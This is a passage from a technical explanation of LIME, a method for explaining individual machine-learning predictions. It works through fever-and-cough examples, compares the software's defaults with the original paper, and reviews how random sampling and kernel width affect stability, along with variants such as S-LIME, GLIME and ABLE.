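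$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

This resembles ordinary regression, except that the target is the black box's output instead of the true answer. LIME doesn't need the patient's true diagnosis, and it explains a wrong flu prediction in the same way as a right one.

The complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ sets a strict limit: it is zero if at most $K$ weights differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. The user sets $K$ to the number of reasons a person can take in. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When the Lasso penalty is high enough, every weight is zero. As it falls, parts enter the sum, usually one at a time, and LIME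 keeps the first $K$. LIME then refits their weights by least squares without the penalty, because the Lasso makes weights too small.

LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, but not on the size of the training data. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

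The objective also allows surrogates that aren't linear. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 14 variants of LIME, including its own. Nine keep some kind of linear surrogate and mostly change how the method draws or weights the copies. Others use rules or trees. A linear surrogate is easier to read, but it can't represent an interaction between features.

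### A worked example with four copies

In the fever-and-cough model, the predicted risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Take the patient with both. There are only two parts, so only four copies are possible, and LIME can use each of them once. Suppose that all four have equal weight, that $K$ is 2, and that the surrogate may also include a constant term, or intercept. The sum with the smallest squared error is then

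$$g = -20 + 40 \cdot \text{fever} + 40 \cdot \text{cough}$$

where each symptom counts as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.

| Copy | Model | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | −20 | 20 |

The coefficient of 40 is the average of two effects. Turning fever on adds 80 to the predicted risk if cough is on and nothing if cough is off. A reader can conclude that fever raised the predicted risk in these copies and that it mattered as much as cough. Without the fever, however, this patient's predicted risk would fall by 80, from 80 to 0, rather than by the 40 that the coefficient might suggest.

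The intercept of −20 is the surrogate's output when both symptoms are off. The model's own output there is 0, and a risk can't be negative. The intercept is a result of fitting the best plane, not a baseline risk.

The surrogate's prediction for this patient is $-20 + 40 + 40 = 60$, while the model's is 80. This gap is a warning that the listed reasons don't add up to the prediction they are supposed to explain. A small gap is less informative, since a surrogate can match the model at one point and still miss how the model's output changes nearby.

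A broader measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The outputs 80, 0, 0 and 0 have a total squared deviation of 4,800 from their average. The surrogate's squared errors add up to $4 \times 20^2 = 1{,}600$, so $R^2$ is two-thirds. The missing 1,600 is the interaction between the symptoms. XGBoost credited this amount entirely to the lower split, whereas LIME leaves it out of the explanation. A decision tree with three leaves would have matched all four outputs exactly.

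LIME coefficients also differ from SHAP values. The SHAP values were 30 for each symptom and added up to 60, the gap between this patient's prediction and the average. LIME's coefficients and intercept add up to the surrogate's prediction, which is also 60 here by coincidence.

The explanation changes with the patient even though the model doesn't. For someone with a fever but no cough, the parts are "has a fever" and "has no cough". The best sum is then

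$$g = 20 + 40 \cdot \text{fever} - 40 \cdot \text{no cough}$$

The fever still counts as evidence for high risk, and the missing cough now counts as evidence against it. The surrogate predicts 20 and the model predicts 0, so the gap is again 20.

The formula $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ has no intercept, so the surrogate's output must be 0 when every part is off. The model's output is also 0 there in this example, but leaving out the intercept would still lower the coefficients from 40 to 26.7 and the surrogate's prediction from 60 to 53.3.

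### How the software treats tables

Ribeiro and colleagues set out the method for text and images, so the code of the LIME package is the best guide to what happens with a table. The source file *lime tabular* contains the steps, and the package's current API reference, *lime package*, lists the same default settings. With those settings, LIME does the following:

1. It divides each numeric column into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so each range holds about a quarter of the patients. If the cut points for age are 35, 50 and 65, a patient aged 70 falls in the range "age > 65". Categories such as blood group stay as they are.
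2. It creates 5,000 rows. The first is the patient. For each of the others, it picks a range or category in every column at random, in proportion to how common that value is in the training data.
3. The model needs an actual age, not a range, so LIME draws one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe this draw as a bell curve cut off at the edges of the range.
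4. It runs the model on these rows. Separately, it writes an on-off version of each row, with a 1 wherever the row is in the same range or category as the patient.
5. It calculates the distance between each on-off row and the patient's row of ones, and turns the distance into a weight. The default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns.
6. It selects up to ten features and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs.

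LIME samples each column independently, so it can create combinations of values that no real patient has, as shuffling a column does in permutation importance.

The rows are also less local than the method's name suggests. A random row falls in the patient's age range only about a quarter of the time, and the same is true of every other numeric column. With 20 numeric columns, a typical row therefore falls outside the patient's range in 15 of them. The explanation is local only because of how LIME weights the rows.

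The on-off distance is the square root of the number of columns that are off. It ignores how far a value has moved. For the patient aged 70, a row aged 64 is exactly as distant as a row aged 20, while a row aged 90 counts as having the same age. If $m$ columns are off, the software's weight works out as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{1.125\,d}\right)$$

The weight is 1 for the patient, about 0.51 for a typical row and 0.41 for a row that has nothing in common with the patient. These values are the same for 5 numeric columns as for 500, because the kernel width grows with the number of columns. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local", and the small range of weights supports their claim.

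### What a coefficient means in a table

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough samples, the coefficients for tables settle at values that an explicit formula gives. The result is easy to interpret. LIME draws the columns independently, and each column that is off shrinks a row's weight by the same factor. Under these conditions, least squares gives column $j$ the coefficient

$$w_j = \big(\text{average output when } j \text{ is on}\big) - \big(\text{average output when } j \text{ is off}\big)$$

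where both averages use the kernel weights. "Off" means any other range, so the coefficient compares the patient's range with all the others together.

For example, suppose that the risk a model predicts rises with age, that age doesn't interact with the other features, and that the averages in the four age ranges are 10, 20, 30 and 60.

| Patient's age | Average risk in this range | Average risk in the other ranges | Coefficient |
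|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 | 10 | 36.7 | −26.7 |
| 36 to 50 | 20 | 33.3 | −13.3 |
| 51 to 65 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Over 65 | 60 | 20 | +40 |

For a patient aged 45, LIME would give the reason "35 < age <= 50" with a coefficient of −13.3. The coefficient means that people in this range have a lower predicted risk than people outside it. It doesn't mean that getting older would lower the risk, since the next range up has a higher predicted risk. For a patient aged 60, LIME would give age a coefficient of zero, although the model's prediction depends on age.

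The formula also gives the weights for the fever-and-cough example under the default settings. Suppose each symptom is a categorical feature and half of the training patients have it. The four copies are then equally common, but their weights are 1 for the patient, 0.64 for each copy with one symptom off and 0.41 for the copy with both off. After weighting, cough is on 61% of the time, so the average output is 48.7 (61% of 80) when fever is on and 0 when it is off. The coefficients rise from 40 to 48.7, the intercept is −29.7, and the surrogate's prediction rises from 60 to 67.8. The numbers would vary slightly in an actual run because LIME samples the rows at random.

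### Where the software departs from the paper

Someone who knows only the 2016 paper would expect different calculations in several places.

| Step | Paper | Software, default for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Making copies | Turn off a random selection of parts | Draw every column from its frequencies in the training data |
| Number of copies | 15,000 in the experiments on explaining predictions | 5,000 |
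| Kernel | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | The square root of that |
| Choosing features | Lasso | Largest weights in a regression on all features |
| Final fit | Least squares, with no intercept in the formula | Ridge regression with an intercept |

The square root in the software's kernel has the same effect as making the kernel about 41% wider, so using the same width in the paper's formula and in the software gives different explanations. With the paper's kernel and the software's default width, the coefficients in the last example would be 56.7 instead of 48.7. The default width is also easy to get wrong, because Garreau and von Luxburg print it as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$, which is about 15% larger than the $0.75\sqrt{d}$ in the code. Shrestha and colleagues give the same value as the code.

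The software still offers the Lasso as an option, but not as the default. According to *lime package*, the automatic setting adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. For more than six, including the default of ten, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The choice of method probably matters little for tables, since the columns are independent in the sample and a feature's weight hardly depends on which others are included. It could matter more when several features are close to the cut-off.

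Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. With 5,000 rows, the penalty has little effect, and Garreau and von Luxburg treat the result as close to ordinary least squares. In the fever-and-cough example, the penalty would lower the coefficients by about 0.1%.

In the LIME paper, $f(x)$ can be either a probability or a yes-or-no answer. But *lime tabular*, which handles tables, stops with an error if a classifier returns only class labels. This restricts its use on secret models, whose owners may reveal a decision but not the probability behind it. The software also accepts models that predict a number, such as a price.

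Users can switch off the division of numeric values into ranges. LIME then draws each value from a bell curve and measures distances in standard deviations, so a small change in a value produces a small distance. By default the bell curve is centred on the average training patient, but another setting centres it on the patient being explained. Without ranges, a coefficient describes how the output changes as the value rises. This is closer to what many readers expect, but the reasons are harder to read because a slope replaces a condition such as "age > 65".

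For images, the *lime package* uses 1,000 copies by default and measures cosine distance, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance. Writing only "we used LIME" in a report doesn't specify any of these choices.

### Choosing a few cases to represent the model

One explanation gives little information about the model's predictions for other patients, and reading thousands of explanations is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick". It selects a few explained cases that together cover as many of the important features as possible. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of cases they are willing to read.

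SP-LIME first runs LIME on many cases and collects the results in a table $\mathcal{W}$, with one row per case and one column per feature. The entry $\mathcal{W}_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of case $i$, without its sign. It is zero if the feature didn't make the list. For text, the importance of a feature is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{W}_{ij}}$$

where $n$ is the number of explained cases. For a set $V$ of chosen cases, the coverage is

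$$c(V, \mathcal{W}, I) = \sum_{j=1}^{d'} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some case } i \text{ in } V \text{ has } \mathcal{W}_{ij} > 0\big]\; I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the total importance of the features that a reader sees at least once. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most $B$ cases with the highest coverage.

Here is an example with four patients and a budget of two:

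| | Fever | Cough | Age | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient B | 50 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Patient D | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Patients A and B each cover fever and cough, for a coverage of 18. Suppose SP-LIME starts with A. B's coefficients have a larger total than C's or D's, but adding B would contribute nothing because the reader has already seen both symptoms. D would contribute 6 and C would contribute 11, so SP-LIME picks C. Together, A and C cover all four features.

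This procedure is greedy, like XGBoost's search for splits. At each step it adds the case that raises coverage most. Checking every possible set would take too long, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 cases out of 1,000. The greedy choice isn't always the best. For example, there might be six equally important features and three explanations that list features 1 to 3, features 4 to 6 and features 2 to 5. With a budget of two explanations, the greedy method picks the longest list first and covers five features, while the other two explanations together cover all six.

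The greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that a case never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one within it. The guarantee is only about coverage, and depends on the explanations being right.

The square root in $I_j$ keeps the features in the same order but narrows the differences between them, so a feature with 100 times the total weight of another has only 10 times its importance. This favours cases that show several moderately important features over cases that show a single dominant one.

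SP-LIME has no ready-made importance formula for images. The word "fever" is the same feature in every text, but the twelfth patch in one photograph doesn't correspond to the twelfth patch in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, and leave the details to later work.

In the LIME package, SP-LIME by default explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and picks five of them. For tabular data, this means running the model on about five million rows. SP-LIME also treats each range as a separate feature, so a case with "age > 65" doesn't cover "age <= 35".

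### How this differs from an XGBoost ranking

SP-LIME calculates importance scores from the finished model's outputs, whereas XGBoost uses the training process. In the fever-and-cough model, fever had a total gain of 1,600 and cough 3,200, only because the tree happened to split on fever first. With four equally weighted copies, LIME gives both symptoms coefficients of size 40 for all four patients, so each symptom has an importance of $\sqrt{4 \times 40}$, or 12.6. A tree that splits on cough first has the same outputs, so it would have the same LIME scores.

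SP-LIME also correctly handles the changed model, in which a cough adds another 10 points of risk. The coefficient for cough rises from 40 to 50, and its importance rises from 12.6 to 14.1, even though its gain in XGBoost fell. Fever's importance stays the same. On this example, SP-LIME agrees with permutation importance and SHAP values because all of them measure how the output responds to the inputs.

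SP-LIME mainly gives the user a handful of cases with reasons for and against, rather than a ranking. In the package's version, "fever" and "no fever" are separate features. With a budget of two, SP-LIME would therefore choose two patients who differ in both symptoms, such as the one with both and the one with neither. A reader would see the symptoms raising one patient's risk and their absence lowering the other's, which a bar chart of gains couldn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people picked the better of two classifiers more often with cases chosen this way than with random ones.

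XGBoost's ranking has the advantage of covering every feature that appears in any split, and it is always the same for a given trained model. SP-LIME can miss a feature that ranks just below the cut-off in every explanation, even if the model uses it for every patient. It can also miss one that matters only for a rare kind of patient, if the cases it explains include no such patient. Its scores vary with the random copies as well.

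Coverage also doesn't reflect whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. Suppose the word "positive" raises the predicted probability of illness in one medical note, where it describes a test result, and lowers it in another, where it describes the patient's mood. Once SP-LIME has picked the first note, the word adds nothing to the second note's coverage, so the reader may never learn that it can have both effects. XGBoost's ranking wouldn't show this either, because it gives the word a single score. But SP-LIME keeps all the explanations it has calculated, so an analyst can look up every note containing the word and compare the signs of its weights.

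## How much does a LIME explanation depend on chance and on its settings?

Later measurements only partly support the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel gives distant copies little weight. On small tables, repeated runs usually give the same main reasons for a prediction but often give different minor ones, and with hundreds of features nearly all the reasons can change. The settings can matter even more, since a narrower kernel can reverse the sign of a coefficient. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) found that both the random copies and the choice of how close they should be made explanations uncertain, even when the model being explained was accurate.

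### Why two runs give different coefficients

The fever-and-cough example used each of the four possible copies once. In practice, LIME draws its copies at random, so the proportions of the four combinations vary slightly from run to run. Fever adds 80 points to the predicted risk in copies that include the cough and nothing in copies that don't. With equal weights, fever's coefficient is therefore roughly 80 times the share of copies that include the cough. The coefficient is about 44 if 55 of 100 copies include the cough, and about 36 if 45 do.

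If each symptom has a 50% chance of being in a copy, the standard deviation of the coefficient between runs is about $40/\sqrt{n}$ points for $n$ copies, which is 4 points with 100 copies and 0.6 points with 5,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many copies.

The coefficient varies because a plain sum can't represent the interaction between the symptoms. If fever always added 40 points, with or without a cough, the surrogate could match the model on every copy, and least squares would return 40 in every run. Variation between runs is therefore partly a sign of poor fit. With tables, LIME also picks a random age within each age range, which adds a second source of variation.

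*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design because every call draws new copies. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but it shows only one of the possible explanations.

### Why near-tied features swap places

Fever and cough have the same true coefficient, so which one ranks higher in a given run is due to chance, however many copies LIME uses. If a cough added one extra point of risk for everyone, the true coefficients with equal weights would be 41 for cough and 40 for fever, and LIME would rank cough first given enough copies.

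| Copies | Standard deviation of fever's coefficient | Chance that fever ranks above cough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | under 1% |

The number of features that LIME keeps determines how visible this is. If LIME can keep only one symptom in the original example, half the runs will keep fever and half will keep cough, and neither explanation will show how close the choice was. Dropping one symptom also makes the other's coefficient about 40% more variable, because the surrogate can no longer account for which copies include the dropped symptom.

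The Lasso, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to choose features, can select features with similar effects in the wrong order, even when the output is an exact weighted sum of the features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested it on the output $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$. With 1,000 samples, the Lasso picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs, although least squares on all three features would have recovered the coefficients exactly. The Lasso picks each new feature by its correlation with the part of the output that the sum doesn't yet explain. When it chooses between $x_2$ and $x_3$, much of every feature's effect is still in that unexplained part, and chance correlations with it can outweigh the small gap between 0.75 and 0.7.

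The same researchers ran LIME on a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 copies and keeping five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation.

They then explained each of 50 tumours 20 times and compared the lists of features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. They also tested a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, so LIME selected from 600 features.

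| Features kept | Breast cancer | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The sepsis results are poor even for the most important feature. They would probably be somewhat better with the LIME package's default settings for tables, which use 5,000 copies and no Lasso. Using five times as many copies would reduce the random variation by a factor of about 2.2.

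### How researchers measure stability

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures based on repeated runs. One, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If three runs select fever and cough, fever and cough, and fever and age, the three pairs of runs share 100%, 50% and 50% of their features, so the VSI is 67%. The Jaccard index is stricter and gives 56% for the same runs.

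The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, counts how many pairs of runs have overlapping intervals, and averages the result over the features. A low CSI is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't show that the coefficients barely change. Using fewer copies makes the coefficients vary more, but it also widens the intervals. If the intervals are accurate, more than 99% of pairs should overlap however noisy the coefficients are.

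Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a boosted-tree model of credit risk, trained on data from Italian lenders. The full dataset covered 56,311 loans, about 3% of them to bad payers, and the model used 20 features. They explained the prediction for one good payer ten times, keeping seven features each time. With one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, the explanations were consistent, and the main reasons were a good credit score and no months with unpaid instalments. With a poor choice of these two settings, each run gave a different explanation. The indices took about ten seconds to calculate on a laptop.

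A different kind of stability concerns similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that two nearly identical inputs should have similar explanations if the model treats them alike. Their measure is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of coefficients that explains input $x$. The measure is high if a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. For each test case, they searched for the nearby input with the highest ratio.

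LIME did poorly in these tests. In one, adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the neural network's predicted probabilities, but it changed the explanations from several methods, and LIME's changed dramatically. Across the experiments, methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were less robust than methods that use the model's gradients.

Random copies could account for some of this. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and drawing new copies changes the coefficients by 0.5, the ratio is 50 even if the model behaves identically at both points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs explanations that ignore it.

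Recent tests on tabular data have found much higher stability between repeated runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained neural networks on eight datasets and measured the cosine similarity of the coefficients, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. Ordinary LIME scored between 0.98 and 0.999, although its surrogates often fitted the model poorly. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coefficients. The coefficients (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9996, even though the second most important feature is different. High cosine scores are so compatible with the unstable feature lists that Zhou and colleagues found.

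Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours. The similarity fell to between 0.65 and 0.98, so explanations varied more between similar cases than between runs. Some of that variation may be correct, because the model can treat neighbouring cases differently.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

The effect of the kernel width can be calculated exactly for the fever-and-cough example. Suppose that turning off one symptom multiplies a copy's weight by $w$, so turning off both multiplies it by $w^2$. Two copies include the fever. The one with both symptoms has a weight of 1 and an output of 80, and the one with only a fever has a weight of $w$ and an output of 0. Their weighted average is $80/(1+w)$. The copies without a fever have an average of 0, so the coefficient is

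$$\frac{80}{1+w}$$

for fever, and by symmetry for cough. The widths in this table are on the software's scale for two columns.

| Kernel width | $w$ | Coefficient of each symptom | Surrogate's prediction for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.64 | 49 | 68 |
| 0.71 | 0.37 | 58 | 74 |
| 0.53 (half the default) | 0.17 | 68 | 78 |
| Close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 80 | close to 80 |

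None of these differences come from chance. No single kernel width is correct, because the width determines which effect a coefficient measures. With a narrow kernel, the coefficient estimates the effect of removing a symptom from this patient, while with a wide one it averages that effect over copies with and without the other symptom.

A narrow kernel makes the surrogate less accurate further from the instance being explained. As $w$ approaches 0, the surrogate's prediction for a patient with neither symptom falls from −20 to −80, while the model's output is 0. If the user turns off the division of numbers into ranges, a narrow enough kernel would also give every numeric feature in an XGBoost model a coefficient of about zero, because the output of a tree ensemble is flat between its split thresholds.

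The width can also determine the sign. Suppose a model's predicted risk is 20 points higher with a certain drug for patients with kidney disease, but 40 points lower with it for everyone else. For a patient who has kidney disease and takes the drug, the drug's coefficient is

$$\frac{20 - 40w}{1+w}$$

if the four combinations are equally common. It is −3.4 at the default width and +11.3 at half that width. A doctor would read the first as a reason for lower risk and the second as a reason for higher risk.

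*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) reports such reversals in real data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features and explained its predictions for the rest. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably already close to zero, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the important reasons reversed.

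Because the default width grows with the number of columns, even irrelevant columns can change an explanation. If the clinic adds 18 columns that the fever-and-cough model ignores, $w$ rises from 0.64 to 0.96. The coefficients of fever and cough fall from 49 to 41, although the model's predictions don't change.

The width also affects how much the coefficients vary by chance. A common way to count how many equally weighted copies a weighted sample is worth is

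$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of copy $i$. With 20 columns that are each on half the time, 5,000 copies are worth about 4,950 at the default width, but only about 100 at a width of 0.71. So the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues credited with making LIME robust can make it noisier. They limit the influence of distant copies, but a narrow kernel leaves very few nearby ones to average over.

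Increasing the width doesn't always make LIME's explanations more stable. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) found that LIME's robustness on images fell as the width rose from 2 to 8. For a version of LIME that adds continuous noise to the input, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast the explanation can change as the input changes. Halving the standard deviation of the noise doubles that limit, so in this case wider sampling gives a stronger guarantee of stability.

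*OptiLIME* (2020) chooses the width that gives the highest stability, measured by the VSI and CSI, while the surrogate still fits the model adequately, measured by $R^2$. This can rule out widths that give noisy or badly fitting explanations, but the right width also depends on whether a doctor wants to know the effect for this patient or the average effect over a wider group.

### What happens at the edge of a range

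Dividing numeric features into ranges creates sudden jumps in their coefficients. In the earlier example with cut points at 35, 50 and 65, the average predicted risks in the four age ranges were 10, 20, 30 and 60. Age has a coefficient of 0 for a patient aged 65 and +40 for a patient aged 66, even if the model predicts the same risk for both.

The choice of cut points also affects the coefficients. If the analyst divides the patients only at age 50, the average risk is 15 for those aged 50 or under and 45 for those over 50. A patient aged 60 then has a coefficient of +30 for age instead of 0, because LIME now compares the patient only with people aged 50 or under.

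Turning off the ranges removes these jumps, but then each coefficient is a slope. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) tests LIME with and without ranges as two separate methods, which seems sensible.

### S-LIME: sampling until the choice is settled

Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the number of copies automatically. Before the Lasso adds each feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates. Let $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$ measure how strongly they are associated with the part of the output not yet explained. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

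$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $s^2$ measures how much the difference varies from copy to copy. $Z_\alpha$ is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because S-LIME estimates whether a second run would choose the same feature, and both runs have sampling noise.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies it needs, creates them and starts again. If the gap is half as large as the test requires, it needs four times as many copies. An exact tie, such as one between fever and cough, would never pass the test, so the user sets a maximum number of copies.

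On the 50 breast cancer cases, S-LIME used up to 10,000 copies and raised the Jaccard index for lists of five features from 0.80 to 0.84. Shorter lists improved more, scoring between 0.92 and 0.98. For sepsis, with up to 100,000 copies, the scores rose from 0.34–0.54 to 0.78–1. Ordinary LIME used only 1,000 copies, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from S-LIME's test and how much from using more copies.

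The test allows fewer copies for an easy case than for a hard one. It deals only with the random choice of features, so the result still depends on the kernel width and the ranges.

### GLIME: drawing nearby copies directly

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute much of LIME's instability on images to the kernel weights. Their version of the kernel has a width of 0.25 and gives a copy with $m$ patches missing a weight of $e^{-16m}$, so a single missing patch reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth. In a picture with 20 patches, only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one patch missing, so nearly all have even smaller weights. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, and their order is largely random.

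One test on 100 ImageNet photographs compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from ten random seeds. The Jaccard index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 altered copies of each photograph. But the test used a much narrower kernel than the LIME package does. Both use a width of 0.25 for images, but the package measures cosine distance, which gives a copy with half its patches missing a weight of at least 0.25. The package's default settings may therefore be considerably more stable than these results suggest.

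GLIME-Binomial, the GLIME variant closest to LIME, uses the kernel to decide which copies to draw. It keeps each part with probability $1/(1+w)$ and gives every copy the same weight. In the fever-and-cough example, the cough is then present in a share $1/(1+w)$ of the copies, so fever's coefficient is still $80/(1+w)$ on average. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited copies, but LIME gives most of its copies very little weight. At a width of 0.71 with 20 columns, 5,000 LIME copies are equivalent to about 100 equally weighted ones, whereas all 5,000 would count fully in GLIME-Binomial.

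Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial was stable with only 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25, but this is doubtful evidence that its explanations are better. According to their formula, any given patch has about a one in nine million chance of being removed at that width, so all 400 copies would almost certainly be identical to the original photograph. An explanation based on them could be perfectly stable and contain no information. GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer copies than LIME at larger widths, and those results are more convincing.

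The user still has to choose the width. GLIME can also add random noise to the input instead of removing parts of it. The user then doesn't have to decide what should replace a missing patch, but the explanation describes how the model responds to noise rather than to the removal of parts.

HF-LIME, from Shrestha and colleagues, also draws its copies close to the case being explained, but it replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one. In their tests, its errors in imitating the model were 64.8% smaller than LIME's on average. They also expected its results to vary less between runs, but these tests measured only fit. The error still depended on the kernel width. For a random forest trained on wine data, HF-LIME's typical error in the predicted probability rose from 0.005 at a width of 0.1 to 0.065 at the default width, while LIME's rose from 0.041 to 0.376. Part of the increase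 is unavoidable, because with a wider kernel the surrogate has to imitate the model over a larger region.

### ABLE: sampling around the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, changed where the copies come from. ABLE looks for the nearby boundary at which the model's answer changes, for example from "flu" to "no flu":

1. It creates 150 slightly altered copies of the case.
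2. For each copy, it searches for a small change that flips the model's answer, then for another small change that flips it back. This gives a pair of points close to the boundary, one on each side.
3. It fits a simple classifier to all the pairs and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

The researchers tested ABLE on six datasets, with three types of neural network for each. They added slight noise to each case and compared the five most important features before and after, using the Jaccard index. The average was 0.878 for LIME, 0.903 for GLIME and between 0.901 and 0.932 for the four versions of ABLE. LIME already scored a perfect 1 in four of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The largest difference was for one network trained on forest data, where LIME scored 0.311 and the best version of ABLE scored 1.

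ABLE's coefficients describe which features separate the two answers near the boundary. For a patient with a predicted flu risk of 99%, those features may be quite different from the ones that made the risk so high. The user still has to choose the radius, which is how far the altered copies can be from the original. In the tests, a larger radius made the explanation fit the model slightly less well.

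Three of the four versions use the model's gradients to find the boundary. XGBoost's trees have no useful gradients with respect to their inputs because their output changes in steps, so only the fourth version, which needs only the model's outputs, would suit them. Its average stability was 0.901, about the same as GLIME's, but it took two to four seconds per explanation, while GLIME took about 0.2 seconds.

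## When does LIME misdescribe the model?

LIME's explanations are most reliable when a model adds up the separate effects of its features. Even with unlimited altered copies of the case being explained, they can be wrong if the features interact, if the model's response to a feature is curved or stepped, if the copies are unlike any real case, or if the true reason for the prediction isn't one of the parts that LIME can turn off.

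The main evidence in LIME's favour comes from models simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited them so that no prediction used more than ten words. They therefore knew which words mattered for each test review, and counted how many appeared in a ten-word LIME explanation. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of these words for both model types and both sets of reviews.

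A simpler method did much worse on the trees. It removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing one feature of a tree's input often has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a model calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "boring", and a review contains both. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its copies of the review lack both words, and the changed prediction for those copies shows that the words matter.

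But this test measures only whether the right words are on the list. It ignores the size and sign of their coefficients and doesn't penalise extra words. If a prediction depended on three words, a list of those three and seven useless ones would still score 100%. A logistic regression is also an easy case, because it is itself a weighted sum, which a formula converts into a probability. LIME would also score 100% on the fever-and-cough model, even though its default settings give each symptom a coefficient of 49 and losing either symptom would lower this patient's risk by 80.

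### Interactions that cancel out

With a stronger interaction, LIME can miss the important features altogether. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80 for patients with exactly one of two symptoms, fever or cough, and 0 for everyone else. A patient with both symptoms has a predicted risk of 0, and losing either one would raise it to 80. If the four possible copies of this patient have equal weight, the average output is 40 whether fever is present or absent, so fever's coefficient is zero, as is cough's.

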